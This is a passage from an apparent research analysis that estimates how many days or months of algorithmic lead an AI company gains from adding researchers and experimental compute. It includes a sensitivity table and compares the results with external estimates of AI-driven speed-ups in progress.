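| 10% more researchers | 0.3%; 1 day; 3 days | 0.6%; 2 days; 5 days | 2.7%; 7 days; 17 days | λ; growth of effort and labour's share |
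| 10% more of both | 1.2%; 4 days; 14 days | 1.9%; 6 days; 15 days | 5%; 14 days; 30 days | λ; growth of effort |
| Twice the researchers | 2.2%; 7 days; 24 days | 5.3%; 15 days; 41 days | 25%; 65 days; 139 days | λ; growth of effort and labour's share |
| Twice as much of both | 11%; 33 days; 113 days | 17%; 49 days; 127 days | 50%; 125 days; 252 days | λ; growth of effort |
| Ten times the researchers | 5.9%; 18 days; 64 days | 22%; 62 days; 159 days | 155%; 11 months; 19 months | λ; labour's share and growth of effort |
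| Ten times as much of both | 53%; 5 months; 16 months | 94%; 8 months; 18 months | 450%; 22 months; 35 months | λ; growth of effort |

The last column shows which input changes the central estimate most when moved from its pessimistic to its optimistic value, with the others held fixed. For the first-year lead, that input is λ in every row, and it changes the lead by a factor of 2.7 to 2.8. λ has no effect on the limit. The growth of effort changes the limit by a factor of 2.2, and labour's share changes it by about as much when only researchers are added.

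σ matters only for large additions of researchers alone. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increases the limit on the lead by 15% for a doubling and by 80% for a tenfold increase. In the central set, ten times as many researchers with the same chips gain 62 days in the first year, not much more than the 49 days from doubling both. If σ were close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments version, the gains in the researchers-only rows would almost disappear.

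A single researcher's effect depends more on the discount and her ability than on anything in the parameter sets. If she is among the most productive 1% under the skewed distribution discussed earlier, and nobody comparable would have taken her place, her effect could be about a hundred times what the table shows, or nine hours gained in the first year in the central set.

Removing the discount roughly doubles every result for a 10% increase. For a doubling of both inputs in the central set, it raises the first-year lead from 49 to 87 days and the limit from about four months to seven. The discount is least suitable for a tenfold increase in labour from AI agents, since agents don't leave other jobs in the field, but they do use chips that the company could have used for experiments.

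Two comparisons suggest the central set may be too pessimistic about labour. If effective labour at Anthropic rose 2.5-fold, as Kwa's central estimate suggests, the central set predicts that progress became 12% faster, and the optimistic set predicts 66%. METR's findings imply that AI sped up progress by about 72%, or 24% at the low end. The central set also predicts only a 1.7x speed-up from 900 times the labour, below Forethought's range of 2x to 32x, while the optimistic set predicts 42x, above it. Forethought's range is partly a judgement, and METR may credit AI with gains that had other causes, so neither comparison justifies replacing the central set with the optimistic one. But the true effect of adding only researchers is more likely to be above the central estimate than below it.

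These leads are in algorithms. At the growth rates used earlier, the resulting lead in what AI models can do is about 42% as long, unless better algorithms also lead companies to buy more chips. In the central set, a permanent doubling of both researchers and experimental compute would then make a given capability arrive three weeks earlier after one year of the doubling, and less than two months earlier in the long run.
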